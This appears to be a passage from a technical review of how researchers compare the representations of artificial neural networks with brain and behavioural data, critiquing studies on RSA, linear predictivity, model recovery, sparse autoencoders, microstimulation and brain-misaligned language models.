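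Geometry is more useful for rejecting explanations than for confirming them. If a brain region discards an object's position and keeps only its identity, its responses to the same object in different positions should have almost no distance between them, after allowing for noise. A reliably large distance would count against this explanation, whatever the tuning of the individual neurons. A geometry that fits the explanation is weaker evidence, because rival mechanisms may predict the same distances.

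A single overall score is a much weaker test. Network C in the example above scored over 0.99 with network A despite lacking a whole feature. To learn whether two systems share a weak but important feature, a researcher has to test for it directly, for instance by checking whether a readout can recover it from each system or by comparing only items that differ in that feature.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote, hope to remove accidents of development and random variation to reach the brain's "representational core". Canonicalisation is one attempt to do this for artificial networks, but what counts as an accident depends on the research question. For example, the offset between two rings is irrelevant to whether two systems can report an object's orientation, but it determines whether each unit stands for one of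 the four main directions or every direction involves a mixture of units.

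## Which comparison picks out brain-like models

Arguments about which differences a measure should ignore are hard to settle in the abstract. Researchers can instead test the measures on questions whose answers they already know, such as which networks share a design or which network produced a set of responses. Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so some researchers use another person's brain as the standard.

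### Separating families of networks

Some studies find that convolutional networks and transformers match brain data about equally well, although their designs differ greatly. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, considered whether the measures used to compare them with brains are too insensitive to show a difference. They sorted 35 networks trained on ImageNet into six families. Four families were convolutional networks or transformers, divided by whether they were trained with labels, and the other two were the hybrid designs ConvNeXt and Swin. They compared the networks' second-to-last layers on 50 photographs from each ImageNet category.

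A measure does well on this test if it scores pairs of networks from the same family higher than pairs from different families. The first statistic, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen same-family pair outscores a randomly chosen different-family pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second, $d'$, is the gap between the average same-family score and the average different-family score, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The third is the silhouette score described earlier.

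| Measure | AUC | $d'$ | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.93 | 3.95 | 0.56 |
| Soft matching | 0.90 | 3.59 | 0.29 |
| Procrustes | 0.90 | 3.03 | 0.21 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.81 | 2.02 | 0.13 |

A mixed pair outscores a same-family pair about 7 per cent of the time with RSA and about 19 per cent of the time with linear predictivity. Among the three fitted measures, separation gets worse as the map becomes more flexible, although soft matching and Procrustes are nearly tied on AUC. A flexible map can undo some of the differences that distinguish the families.

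This doesn't show that RSA is better at detecting brain-like networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on a human intuition about which networks belong together, and that networks from different families may have converged. A measure could also separate families by an architectural detail unrelated to how brain-like they are. For example, if all the convolutional networks gave only positive responses and all the transformers gave both positive and negative ones, counting negative responses would separate the two groups perfectly without measuring their similarity to brains.

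Convolutional networks trained with labels also supply 91 of the 125 same-family pairs. Many of those pairs are close variants of the same design, so the pooled AUC depends heavily on pairs that are fairly easy to identify as same-family.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, by the same group, adds a test on brains. It uses fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs in ten visual regions of four people. A measure does well if it gives high scores when comparing the same region across people and low scores when comparing different regions, much as Thobani and colleagues required of their maps. RSA and soft matching again did better than linear predictivity. This test is closer to the question of brain-likeness, but it only compares brain data from the same scanner, so a measure that does well may still give misleading scores when comparing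 a network with a brain.

The same paper also combines the measures by turning each one's scores into a graph of links between systems, repeatedly strengthening the links that the other graphs support, and averaging the results. The combined scores separated families and brain regions more clearly than any single measure did. But a high combined score no longer shows whether two systems share geometry, tuning or decodable information.

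Which measure does best can depend on the known answer used to test it. The ReSi benchmark trains ten copies of each of 14 architectures from different random starting points, which gives 45 pairs per architecture. Among other things, it checks whether similarity scores track how much two copies differ in accuracy or in their outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which compares its own measures with 24 others on this benchmark, notes that a measure's performance depends strongly on the task.

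### Recovering the model that produced the data

In most of these tests, the networks' responses contained no noise. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) used noisy data in a model-recovery test, which generates data from a known model and checks whether the usual analysis identifies that model. The test used 20 image networks and the THINGS judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out.

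To turn a network into a simulated participant, they first calculated similarities between objects from its responses $X$, after a linear map $W$:

$$S=XW(XW)^\top,\qquad P(c\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{S_{ab}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The simulated participant tends to reject the object outside the most similar pair. If the similarities are 2 for $a$ and $b$, 1 for $a$ and $c$, and 0 for $b$ and $c$, and $T=1$, it rejects $c$ 67 per cent of the time, $b$ 24 per cent and $a$ 9 per cent. A larger $T$ makes the choices more random. Avitan and Golan set $T$ so that the simulated choices were as variable as human choices. In humans, the majority choice of other people predicts an individual's choice 67.8 per cent of the time.

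Each simulation then had four steps:

1. Fit one network's map $W$ to 4.5 million human judgements.
2. Use the fitted network to simulate choices about new sets of three objects.
3. Fit all 20 networks to the simulated choices from scratch, including the network that generated them.
4. Predict choices about objects left out of the fitting, and record whether the generating network predicts best.

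Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each dataset size, 30 for each of 20 networks, so guessing would pick the right network 5 per cent of the time. The analysis identified it less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80 per cent of the time even with 4.2 million. Adding ten more networks lowered the last figure to about 70 per cent. The analysis was not much better at the coarser task of identifying whether the generating network had learned from labels, from images alone or from images with captions, with an accuracy of 73.7 per cent.

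The true model can lose the comparison even though one setting of its map reproduces the process behind the data exactly. The fit has to find that setting from noisy choices, and a penalty holds the map close to its starting point. If the network's original geometry was unlike people's, its map has to change more than the map of a model that started closer.

The simulations support this explanation. Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting each network to human judgements changed its distances, using one minus a correlation between the distances before and after fitting. The change was 0.17 for a version of CLIP, which the analysis often picked when another network had generated the data, and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which the analysis often failed to identify as the source. Networks were also harder to identify if their fitted representations had a high effective dimension. Reducing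 every network to 500 components did not improve identification, so differences in the number of units did not cause the errors.

Every network in these simulations was first fitted to human judgements, which made the networks much more alike. This is realistic, because researchers do the same fitting when they compare models with people. So if CLIP predicts real human choices best, that shows a linear map can bring it close to human judgements, but it is weak evidence that people represent objects as CLIP does.

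### The price of a flexible fit

Avitan and Golan also varied how much the map could change each network. The table summarises their reported accuracies for predicting real human choices, where guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Adjustment allowed | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 37–54% |
| A weight for each unit | 49% | 40–56% |
| 30 weighted sums of units | 56% | 51–59% |
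| Any linear map | 55% | 51–60% |

A flexible map raises the average by about 12 points and roughly halves the gap between the best and worst networks. It also changes their ranking, moving one SimCLR network, trained without labels, from 17th place to 5th. When Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery test with each kind of map, more flexible maps gave better predictions but fewer correct identifications.

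The top row shows the comparison of relational geometry without any adjustment, and the result favours geometric measures for telling models apart. Part of that advantage is built into the test, because the generating network already makes exactly the right predictions and, with enough data, will almost always score best. The true model of human vision is not among the 20 candidates, and if it resembles one of them only after some reweighting, a comparison that allows none could unfairly reject that candidate. An average accuracy of 43 per cent also means that most unadjusted networks are poor accounts of human judgement.

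The problem may be more or less severe for brain recordings, which give many continuous responses to each item instead of one choice out of three. Avitan and Golan draw no conclusion about brain recordings, but they review earlier work by Han and colleagues, who used noiseless network activations as the data. CKA ranked the true architecture first whenever it was a candidate, while linear regression identified most architectures but not all. When Han and colleagues left the true architecture out, CKA was poor at picking even the right family, and regression was somewhat better. This result counts against the conclusion that geometric measures are generally better at recognising families, and it comes from the case that resembles brain research.

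### Fitting a region's place among the others

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, used another person's brain as the standard for judging networks. Their fMRI data came from ten people watching three-second video clips. They used 1,000 clips to fit regressions and choose layers, then tested on 102 others that each person saw ten times. They scored 47 image and video networks against 19 visual regions, using RSA and linear predictivity.

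V-JEPA 2, a family of video models, scored highest overall under both measures. These models are trained without labels to predict the learned features of hidden parts of a video instead of the pixels. In most regions, however, several very different networks did about as well, including versions of CLIP and a model trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes.

Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled the ten people to get a 95 per cent range for the top network's average score, and treated any network whose own average fell in that range as tied with it. This rule is generous because it can miss a consistent difference that a comparison within each person would find. For example, if one network beat another by 0.01 in every person, but scores varied between people by about 0.1, the two would count as tied. Some of the reported ties may therefore come from the rule and not from the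 measures.

The comparison with other brains is more informative. Under linear predictivity, the best networks matched or beat another person's brain in almost every region. In LO1, a region of lateral visual cortex, a version of CLIP scored 1.33 times as high as another person's brain. Networks have this advantage because their responses contain no noise, and the measure has little room left to rank the best of them. RSA scores did not saturate in this way, and even V-JEPA 2 reached at most 0.86 of the score between two people.

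To separate the tied networks, Höfling and colleagues asked how a network that matches one region relates to all the others. For V1 the test works as follows:

1. Compare one person's V1 with all 19 regions of a second person, and divide each score by the typical score between two people for that region. The resulting 19 numbers are V1's alignment pattern.
2. Leave out one person and average V1's patterns over all pairs of the remaining people. This average is the reference.
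3. Compare the others' V1 with the left-out person's 19 regions, and correlate each pattern with the reference. The result shows how reproducible the pattern is across people.
4. Put the network layer that best matches V1 in the place of a person's V1, and correlate its pattern with the same reference.

The invented example below has only four regions. MT is a region that responds strongly to motion.

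| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | MT | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | – |
| Network A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.67 |

Both networks score 0.5 against V1, so a standard benchmark would rank them equal. Network A resembles V1 specifically, and its similarity falls off across the other regions just as V1's does. Network B is about equally similar to every region, so it probably matches V1 through features that all visual regions share.

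In the real data, the patterns were stable across people, with average RSA correlations ranging from 0.68 for V4 and V8 to 0.91 for V1. Every network fell short of these correlations. The networks with the best scores for a region often did not have the best patterns, and the leading V-JEPA 2 models did poorly on patterns for most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be equivalent to the best on both scores and patterns, few candidates remained for most regions.

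To check that the patterns reflect something about the brain beyond fMRI, they also correlated each region's alignment pattern with the density of its connections to the other regions, using scans of the brain's wiring from 1,065 people. The correlation was 0.82 for V1 and 0.80 for V2, but only 0.06 for V4, and it was above chance in six of the 19 regions. The alignment patterns therefore match independent anatomical data well in early visual areas, but much less well elsewhere.

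### Whether the pattern test is too strict

A model's relation to V4 and MT is relevant even to a researcher who only wants to model V1. The network does not need to contain those other regions, because a layer that responded exactly as V1 does would reproduce V1's pattern, which depends only on V1's responses and on the brains it is compared with. Höfling and colleagues argue that a good model of V1 should not predict higher regions just as well, since visual features become more complex along the pathway. A layer that predicts those regions equally well must contain information that V1 does not.

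In principle, the test is fair to a complete model of one region, but it can penalize a partial one. A network that captures V1's responses to edges but misses its responses to motion could have the wrong pattern, even though what it captures is right. The test also penalizes a network that contains everything in V1 plus a lot of extra information. Höfling and colleagues say that such a network may still be useful for predicting brain activity, without being a model of how the brain computes.

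The brain's pattern may also include influences that no purely visual network could reproduce. The clips probably drew people's attention and eyes to the same places, which could affect many brain regions at once in every viewer. Two people would share these effects with each other but not with a network. Falling short of the brain-to-brain standard is therefore weaker evidence against a network than scoring below another network.

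Some features of the calculation add noise too. Correlation ignores how large the differences in a pattern are, so Network B gets −0.67 for variations of only 0.05, which measurement error could easily produce. Dividing by the score between two people is risky where that score is small. In V6, one network's linear predictivity score was 0.01 before division and −0.28 after it. Höfling and colleagues also chose each network's layer by score alone, so another layer might have had a better pattern.

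### Comparing only what a decision needs

All of these measures count differences between items whether or not those differences matter for a task. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, restricted the comparison to the information needed to tell two categories apart.

To compare two systems on cars and chairs, for example, they reduced each system's responses to 25 principal components and found the axis that best separates the two categories. An image's position on that axis is its decision variable, which measures how strongly the system's activity favours one category over the other. They then correlated the two systems' decision variables, separately for the images in each category, and averaged the results over all pairs of categories.

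Two systems can make identical choices and still differ on this measure. Suppose one system places three cars at 1, 2 and 3 on the car side of the axis, and the other places the same cars at 3, 2 and 1. Both classify all three correctly, but the clearest case for one system is the most doubtful for the other, and the correlation is −1.

Noise would lower these correlations, so Qian and colleagues divided them by a split-half reliability, as in the noise ceilings described earlier. Here, though, they split each system's units rather than the repeated trials. If halves of different systems correlate at 0.3 and halves of the same system correlate at 0.6, the corrected value is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

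They applied this to 3,200 images of eight kinds of object, with recordings of 100 neurons in areas V4 and IT of each of two macaques. For the networks, they used the second-to-last layer.

| Compared with a monkey | Average decision-variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger or multimodal data | 0.24 |
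| Raw pixels | 0.15 for one monkey, 0.20 for the other |

The networks matched the monkeys about half as well as the monkeys matched each other. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet matched the monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and match across the 43 networks. A second set of recordings, from a single monkey, gave a correlation of −0.84. Early Brain-Score results had instead found that more accurate networks matched the brain better, at least up to a point.

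Simple cues in the images, such as silhouettes, may partly explain this. The pixel baseline, a classifier given only the pixels, told two categories apart about 70 per cent of the time, so such cues are present. Qian and colleagues suggest that some of the agreement between systems comes from them. If more accurate networks discard more of these cues than monkeys do, they could agree less with the monkeys even if their object representations were no less brain-like. Removing the contribution of pixels before comparing the systems would test this.

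RSA applied to whole categories also showed the decline, so the result does not depend on the new measure. RSA scores generally rose and fell with decision-variable correlations. In a simulation, however, fluctuations shared by two systems but unrelated to the task raised RSA scores while barely affecting the decision-variable correlation. A researcher who cares about object recognition therefore has reason to prefer decision-variable correlation when shared but irrelevant features might dominate the distances that RSA compares.

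An older approach compares only the final choices, using Cohen's kappa, which measures how much more often than chance two observers are right or wrong on the same images. Kappa depends heavily on accuracy. If a person is right on 90 per cent of images and a network on 50 per cent, they can match on at most 60 per cent, and chance alone gives 50 per cent, so kappa cannot exceed 0.2. Earlier studies had found extremely low kappa between people and networks, which Qian and colleagues attribute partly to such gaps in accuracy. When they used the same kind of classifier to read out both brains and networks, they found a kappa of 0.22 between the monkeys and 0.13 between monkeys and networks.

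"Decision" is somewhat misleading here because the monkeys only looked at the images, and nothing shows that they would use this axis to make a choice.

The choice of brain areas could also exaggerate the gap. Qian and colleagues pooled neurons from V4 and IT but compared them only with each network's second-to-last layer. Agreement between monkeys was higher in V4 (0.63) than in IT (0.41), so much of it may come from V4, an intermediate area that there is little reason to expect such a late layer to resemble. Comparing V4 with middle layers and IT with late ones would show how much of the gap remains.

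## Whether the correspondences can be read and tested

Even a good ranking of models doesn't show what the best ones share with the brain. If a layer's distances correlate with those of IT at 0.5, the agreement could come from animals, textures or many small features at once. Pairing items without labels is more informative, because each wrong pair shows which items were confused. In the THINGS study, for example, the wrong pairs tended to join objects of a similar kind. A shared dimension or feature is more informative still, because a researcher can look at the items that score highest on it, describe what they have in common, and test that description on other data or by intervening.

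### Dimensions that recur across vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extracted such dimensions from relational geometry. They showed 162 vision networks 22,248 photographs, 12 of each of the 1,854 THINGS objects, and recorded the layer before the output. For each network, they converted the distance between photographs $i$ and $j$ into a similarity between 0 and 1:

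$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's response to photograph $i$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then searched for a table $W$ with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries, whose inner products reproduce the similarities as closely as possible:

$$\min_{W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert S-WW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

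Each column is a dimension, and each entry is how strongly a photograph expresses that dimension. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the values (1, 0), one of a car has (0, 1), and one of a dog sitting in a car has (0.7, 0.7). Similarity is the inner product of two photographs' values, so the photograph of the dog in the car has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other two, which have a similarity of 0 to each other.

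The ban on negative entries helps make the dimensions readable. The similarities alone cannot determine the axes, because rotating $W$ would leave every inner product unchanged. But a 45-degree rotation would move the car to (−0.71, 0.71), which the ban rules out. The ban doesn't always determine the axes, because if every photograph had large values on both dimensions, a small rotation would keep all the entries positive. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same network, the median agreement between runs was 0.84, where 1 means identical dimensions.

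To find out which dimensions recur, they paired the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network. The universality of dimension $k$ in network $m$ is its average agreement with its partners:

$$U(m,k)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\ne m}\cos^2\left(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of networks, $w_{m,k}$ is the column for that dimension and $\pi(k)$ is its partner. Two columns without negative entries always overlap somewhat, so they corrected the scores using shuffled photographs. The 8,100 dimensions then scored between almost 0 and 0.54. Even the most universal dimension therefore recurs only imperfectly. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to the minimum.

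Online participants judged whether the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions shared a concept, an appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. For 80 per cent of the most universal dimensions, they chose a concept, alone or with an appearance. Object category accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in the most universal tenth of dimensions and about 29 per cent in the least universal tenth.

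These labels are useful but rough. A typical rater agreed with the majority 67 per cent of the time. The 64 photographs are only 0.3 per cent of the collection, so a label may describe only the photographs that score highest on a dimension. Collecting 12 photographs of each object also makes it easy for networks to converge on object categories.

Removing a dimension worsened the fit to the network's similarity table by about the same amount whether or not it was universal (the rank correlation was 0.01). An overall similarity score can therefore depend heavily on dimensions that few other networks have and that people often cannot interpret.

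Mahner and colleagues found no reliable effect of architecture, size, accuracy or amount of training data on universality, and concluded that no single design choice explains it. Some of these comparisons were small, with as few as nine networks. In one controlled group of 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, the training task accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in universality, and object and scene classification produced the most universal dimensions. All the networks in this group scored low, so the task does not explain why other networks reach higher scores.

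### Whether the shared dimensions predict neurons better

For each network, Mahner and colleagues used ridge regression on the 50 dimensions to predict recordings from macaque IT. Networks with more universal dimensions predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 networks. When they split each network's dimensions at the median universality score, the universal half predicted IT significantly better than the model-specific half ($p<0.001$). With 162 networks, even a small advantage could reach that level, so the p-value does not show how large the advantage is.

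The size of the difference is clearer for human judgements. The universal halves predicted which of three objects a person would pick as the odd one out 42 per cent of the time, and the model-specific halves 37 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. The difference is real, but 42 per cent is far below the 67.8 per cent reached by using other people's majority choice. The two tests also support different claims, because the behavioural test used similarities between photographs directly and so tested relational geometry, whereas the IT test used a fitted map.

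Unstable extraction could explain part of why universal dimensions predict neurons better than model-specific ones. A poorly extracted dimension will seem not to recur in other networks and will also predict neurons badly. Comparing universal and model-specific dimensions that are equally stable across repeated runs would separate the effect of universality from that of stability.

Mahner and colleagues examined nine networks that other researchers had trained further to match human similarity judgements. Universality rose in eight of them, and prediction of IT and human choices also improved. This training therefore seems to make the networks' dimensions more widely shared, although it may simply have strengthened object categories.

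### Sparse autoencoder features and voxels

A single network unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to name. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. For activity $a$, it computes feature strengths $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat a$:

$$z=\max(0,\,Wa+b),\qquad \hat a=W^\top z$$

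Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat a-a\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so most stay at zero for any given image. Ideally, a photograph of a face under a hat would activate one feature for faces, one for hats and few others.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer of six image networks. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as the layer had units (12,288 features for a layer of 768 units). They then compared every feature with every voxel in visual areas of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each person who completed the experiment, the comparison used about 9,000 photographs that only that person had seen. They standardised the responses, so that the cosine between them was an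 ordinary correlation, and assigned each voxel the feature with the highest cosine. This is a form of unit matching, with features in place of units, and does not compare distances among photographs.

When each voxel was paired with its most similar feature from any of the networks, the correlation averaged 0.24 across voxels, with a maximum of 0.76. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of a voxel's variance, though noise limits how high the correlation could be.

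In the last layer of a CLIP transformer, Mao and colleagues looked for the features most similar to brain regions that prefer faces, bodies, scenes, words or food. The photographs that activated those features most strongly showed the corresponding content, so the matches suggested plausible names for the features. In two other networks, the features matched to the body, scene and word regions lacked this selectivity. This evidence is weaker than the labelling in the study of universal dimensions because it consists of the top five photographs for each feature, with no independent raters.

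The matching rule adds a complication, because Mao and colleagues compared voxels with $Wa+b$, before the step that sets negative values to zero. Before that step, a feature is a weighted sum of the layer's units and responds to some degree to every photograph. Its top photographs stay the same, so its name still applies, but the correlation also depends on photographs for which the feature would otherwise be zero. The voxels therefore matched a set of directions learned by the autoencoder, not the sparse activity that makes features easy to read.

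Mao and colleagues report no baseline from shuffled photographs, although searching so many pairs inflates the best score. The inflation is probably small. With 9,000 photographs, unrelated responses typically correlate at about ±0.01, and the best of the 147,456 features in a 12-layer network would reach about 0.05 by chance.

An untrained network would be a more informative control, because an autoencoder trained on its random filters might also produce features that match many voxels well. Choosing the features on some photographs and scoring them on others would also help. For one of the six networks, the best single features had an average similarity of 0.231 to the voxels, while regressions that could use the whole layer averaged 0.190. Each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's units, which a regression can reproduce exactly, so either the regressions were poorly fitted or the two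 scores were not comparable.

As a further check, Mao and colleagues compared the similarities among the voxels' assigned features with those among the voxels' regression weights. The average RSA score ranged from 0.19 to 0.50 across networks. Some agreement was likely because both sets of numbers came from the same network layer and the same brain data. The CLIP transformer, whose features matched voxels best on average, had the lowest score.

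### Two routes through visual cortex

Relational comparison can also show how the brain is organised. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* divided each hemisphere of the same eight people's brains into 180 regions, built a dissimilarity matrix for each region, and then correlated these matrices across people.

Agreement between people was strongest in three groups of regions: early visual cortex, a ventral group that responds to scenes, and a lateral group near areas that respond to motion and bodies. To see how these groups relate, the researchers correlated each region's matrix in one person with the matrices of different regions in other people. They linked the regions by their strongest similarities and found two routes from early visual cortex, one to the ventral group and one to the lateral group.

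The researchers also compared the regions with 37 vision and language models. The language models received captions of the photographs. Vision models matched both routes, while language models matched mainly the lateral route, where they scored higher than vision models. In early and ventral regions, the language models scored near zero or below.

These scores do not explain what separates the routes, so the researchers looked for the axes along which all eight people arranged the photographs most alike. The leading axis in the ventral group ran from wide scenes to close views of objects. In the lateral group, it separated photographs containing people or animals from the rest. The researchers then removed each group's leading axis from that group's distances and measured agreement between people again.

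| Group of regions | What the leading axis separated | Agreement lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual | No clear categories | 8.0% |
| Ventral | Wide scenes and objects | 3.7% |
| Lateral | Living and non-living content | 30.4% |

Nearly a third of the shared geometry in the lateral group depends on one easily named distinction, whether a photograph contains people or animals. When the researchers used only photographs without either, agreement in this group fell sharply and the lateral route became harder to detect. The language models may match this group largely because captions mention people and animals. Removing the axis for this distinction before comparing the models with the brain would show how much agreement remains.

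The two routes appeared again in BOLD5000, a dataset in which four people viewed similar scenes. They did not appear in fMRI data from three people who saw photographs of single objects from the THINGS collection. Those data also came from shorter viewings and a different task, so the choice of images may not be the only reason. The arrows in the study's map run from regions that best match early layers of vision models to regions that best match later ones, and the researchers state that this does not show the causal direction of information flow.

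The finding fits earlier proposals of a scene pathway and of a separate lateral pathway for social perception. Relational comparison made it possible to search the whole cortex without first choosing a contrast, such as faces against houses. Interpreting the result still required breaking the distances down into axes.

### Stimulating a monkey's visual cortex

None of these correlations shows that a match helps to predict what happens when someone changes brain activity. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, tested this in two macaques with electrodes implanted in IT. Their networks were topographic, meaning that the units lie on a flat sheet and training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. This makes it possible to simulate an electric current that spreads from one point. The change in activity at distance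 $d$ from a simulated electrode is

$$\Delta r(d)=\min\left(r_{\mathrm{base}}+\gamma f,\ r_{\max}\right)e^{-d/\lambda}$$

where $r_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the normal firing rate, $f$ is the pulse frequency, $\gamma$ is the strength of its effect and $r_{\max}$ is a cap on the firing rate. The length $\lambda$ grows with the current. At distance $\lambda$, the effect has fallen to 37 per cent of its value at the electrode.

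The experiment had four main steps:

1. Record each monkey's responses to 4,000 computer-generated images. Use linear predictivity to choose a network and an electrode array that match well, then position a simulated array on the network's sheet where its sites correlate best with the real ones.
2. For each real site, generate sequences of seven images that should gradually change its activity.
3. Simulate stimulation in the network and select the combinations of site and sequence with the largest predicted effect on choices.
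4. Show the monkey one image from a sequence, then let it choose which end of the sequence that image resembles more. Stimulate the selected site on half of the trials.

Mehrer and colleagues measured how far stimulation shifted the monkey's choices and compared this with the shift in the network.

| Experiment | Monkey | Correlation between predicted and observed shifts | Average shift in choices |
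|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 ($p=0.024$) | Not significant |
| 1 | 2 | 0.53 ($p=0.019$) | Not significant |
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 ($p=0.8$) | Significant ($p=0.043$) |

In the first experiment, the network predicted which combinations would have larger effects, but stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction overall. In the second experiment, stimulation did move choices in the intended direction, but the network did not predict by how much. Only the first monkey took part in the second experiment, because the signal from the other monkey's electrodes had deteriorated by then.

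The second correlation is weaker evidence against the network than it looks. The published p-values imply about 15 and 19 combinations in the first experiment but only about ten in the second. With only ten combinations, a true correlation of 0.5 would produce a measured correlation of 0.09 or lower roughly one time in nine.

The average shift in the second experiment is weak evidence that the network's guidance helped, because Mehrer and colleagues did not stimulate randomly selected sites with randomly selected sequences for comparison. They designed each sequence around the recorded responses of its site, so stimulating there might shift choices even if the network had played no part in the selection.

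The link between brain and network in this experiment is fitted, using linear predictivity and correlations between paired sites. Distances between images are used only when the network chooses the end of the sequence whose representation is more similar to the sample's. Mehrer and colleagues never compared the monkeys' dissimilarity matrices with the network's. They could have tested relational geometry by taking networks that predict the recorded sites equally well but arrange the images differently, and checking which best predicts the monkeys' choices under stimulation.

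### Training a language model to lose its fit

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, intervened on the model instead of the brain to test whether language models become worse at language when they no longer predict brain activity. They used BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, all small by current standards. They also used two fMRI datasets, one from eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book and the other from six people reading 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*.

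Merlin and Toneva trained each model on two objectives at once. The first was ordinary language modelling, such as predicting the next word. The second used an added linear layer that learned to predict fMRI responses from the model's activity. They reversed the training signal from this layer before it reached the language model, so the model learned to make the layer's predictions fail. They call the result a brain-misaligned model.

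Merlin and Toneva trained the control models in the same way, but shuffled the order of the fMRI images so that they no longer corresponded to the text. They compared a model with its control only if the control predicted brain activity significantly worse and the two did not differ significantly at language modelling. They then trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties from each model's activity, using more than 200 datasets on grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning. A model won on a dataset if it scored significantly higher than the other.

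The control models won significantly more often when the results were averaged over the six combinations of model and fMRI dataset ($p<0.05$). The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both fMRI datasets. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on Harry Potter ($p=0.055$), and the results on the Moth stories were inconsistent. The Moth stories were a poor test for GPT-2 because training had significantly reduced the fit to the brain for only three of the six people. No single area of language, such as grammar or meaning, showed a significant difference when averaged over the six combinations.

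Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These models beat the controls in all six combinations, but they significantly beat the original models in only four. Some of their advantage over the controls may therefore exist because the extra training made the controls worse.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that fit to the brain is important for linguistic ability, but a narrower interpretation explains their results equally well. Brain responses to a story depend on its words, grammar and meaning, so a model trained to remove whatever predicts those responses may also lose some of the information that the classifiers need. The shuffled recordings do not control for this, because little in them can be predicted from the text, so the model has little to remove. A stronger control would train the model to remove whatever predicts another signal that is equally predictable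 from the text but does not come from a brain. If this reduced linguistic ability less, that would be better evidence that the brain signal is special. Requiring the models to be equally good at language modelling helps only partly, because failing to find a significant difference does not show that they are equally good.

This experiment also tests only a fitted map, since Merlin and Toneva measured how well a linear regression predicts each voxel. If that prediction relies on directions with little variance, removing them would barely change the distances between sentences. Researchers could test relational geometry by training a language model to lose its RSA match with the brain and measuring what else it loses.
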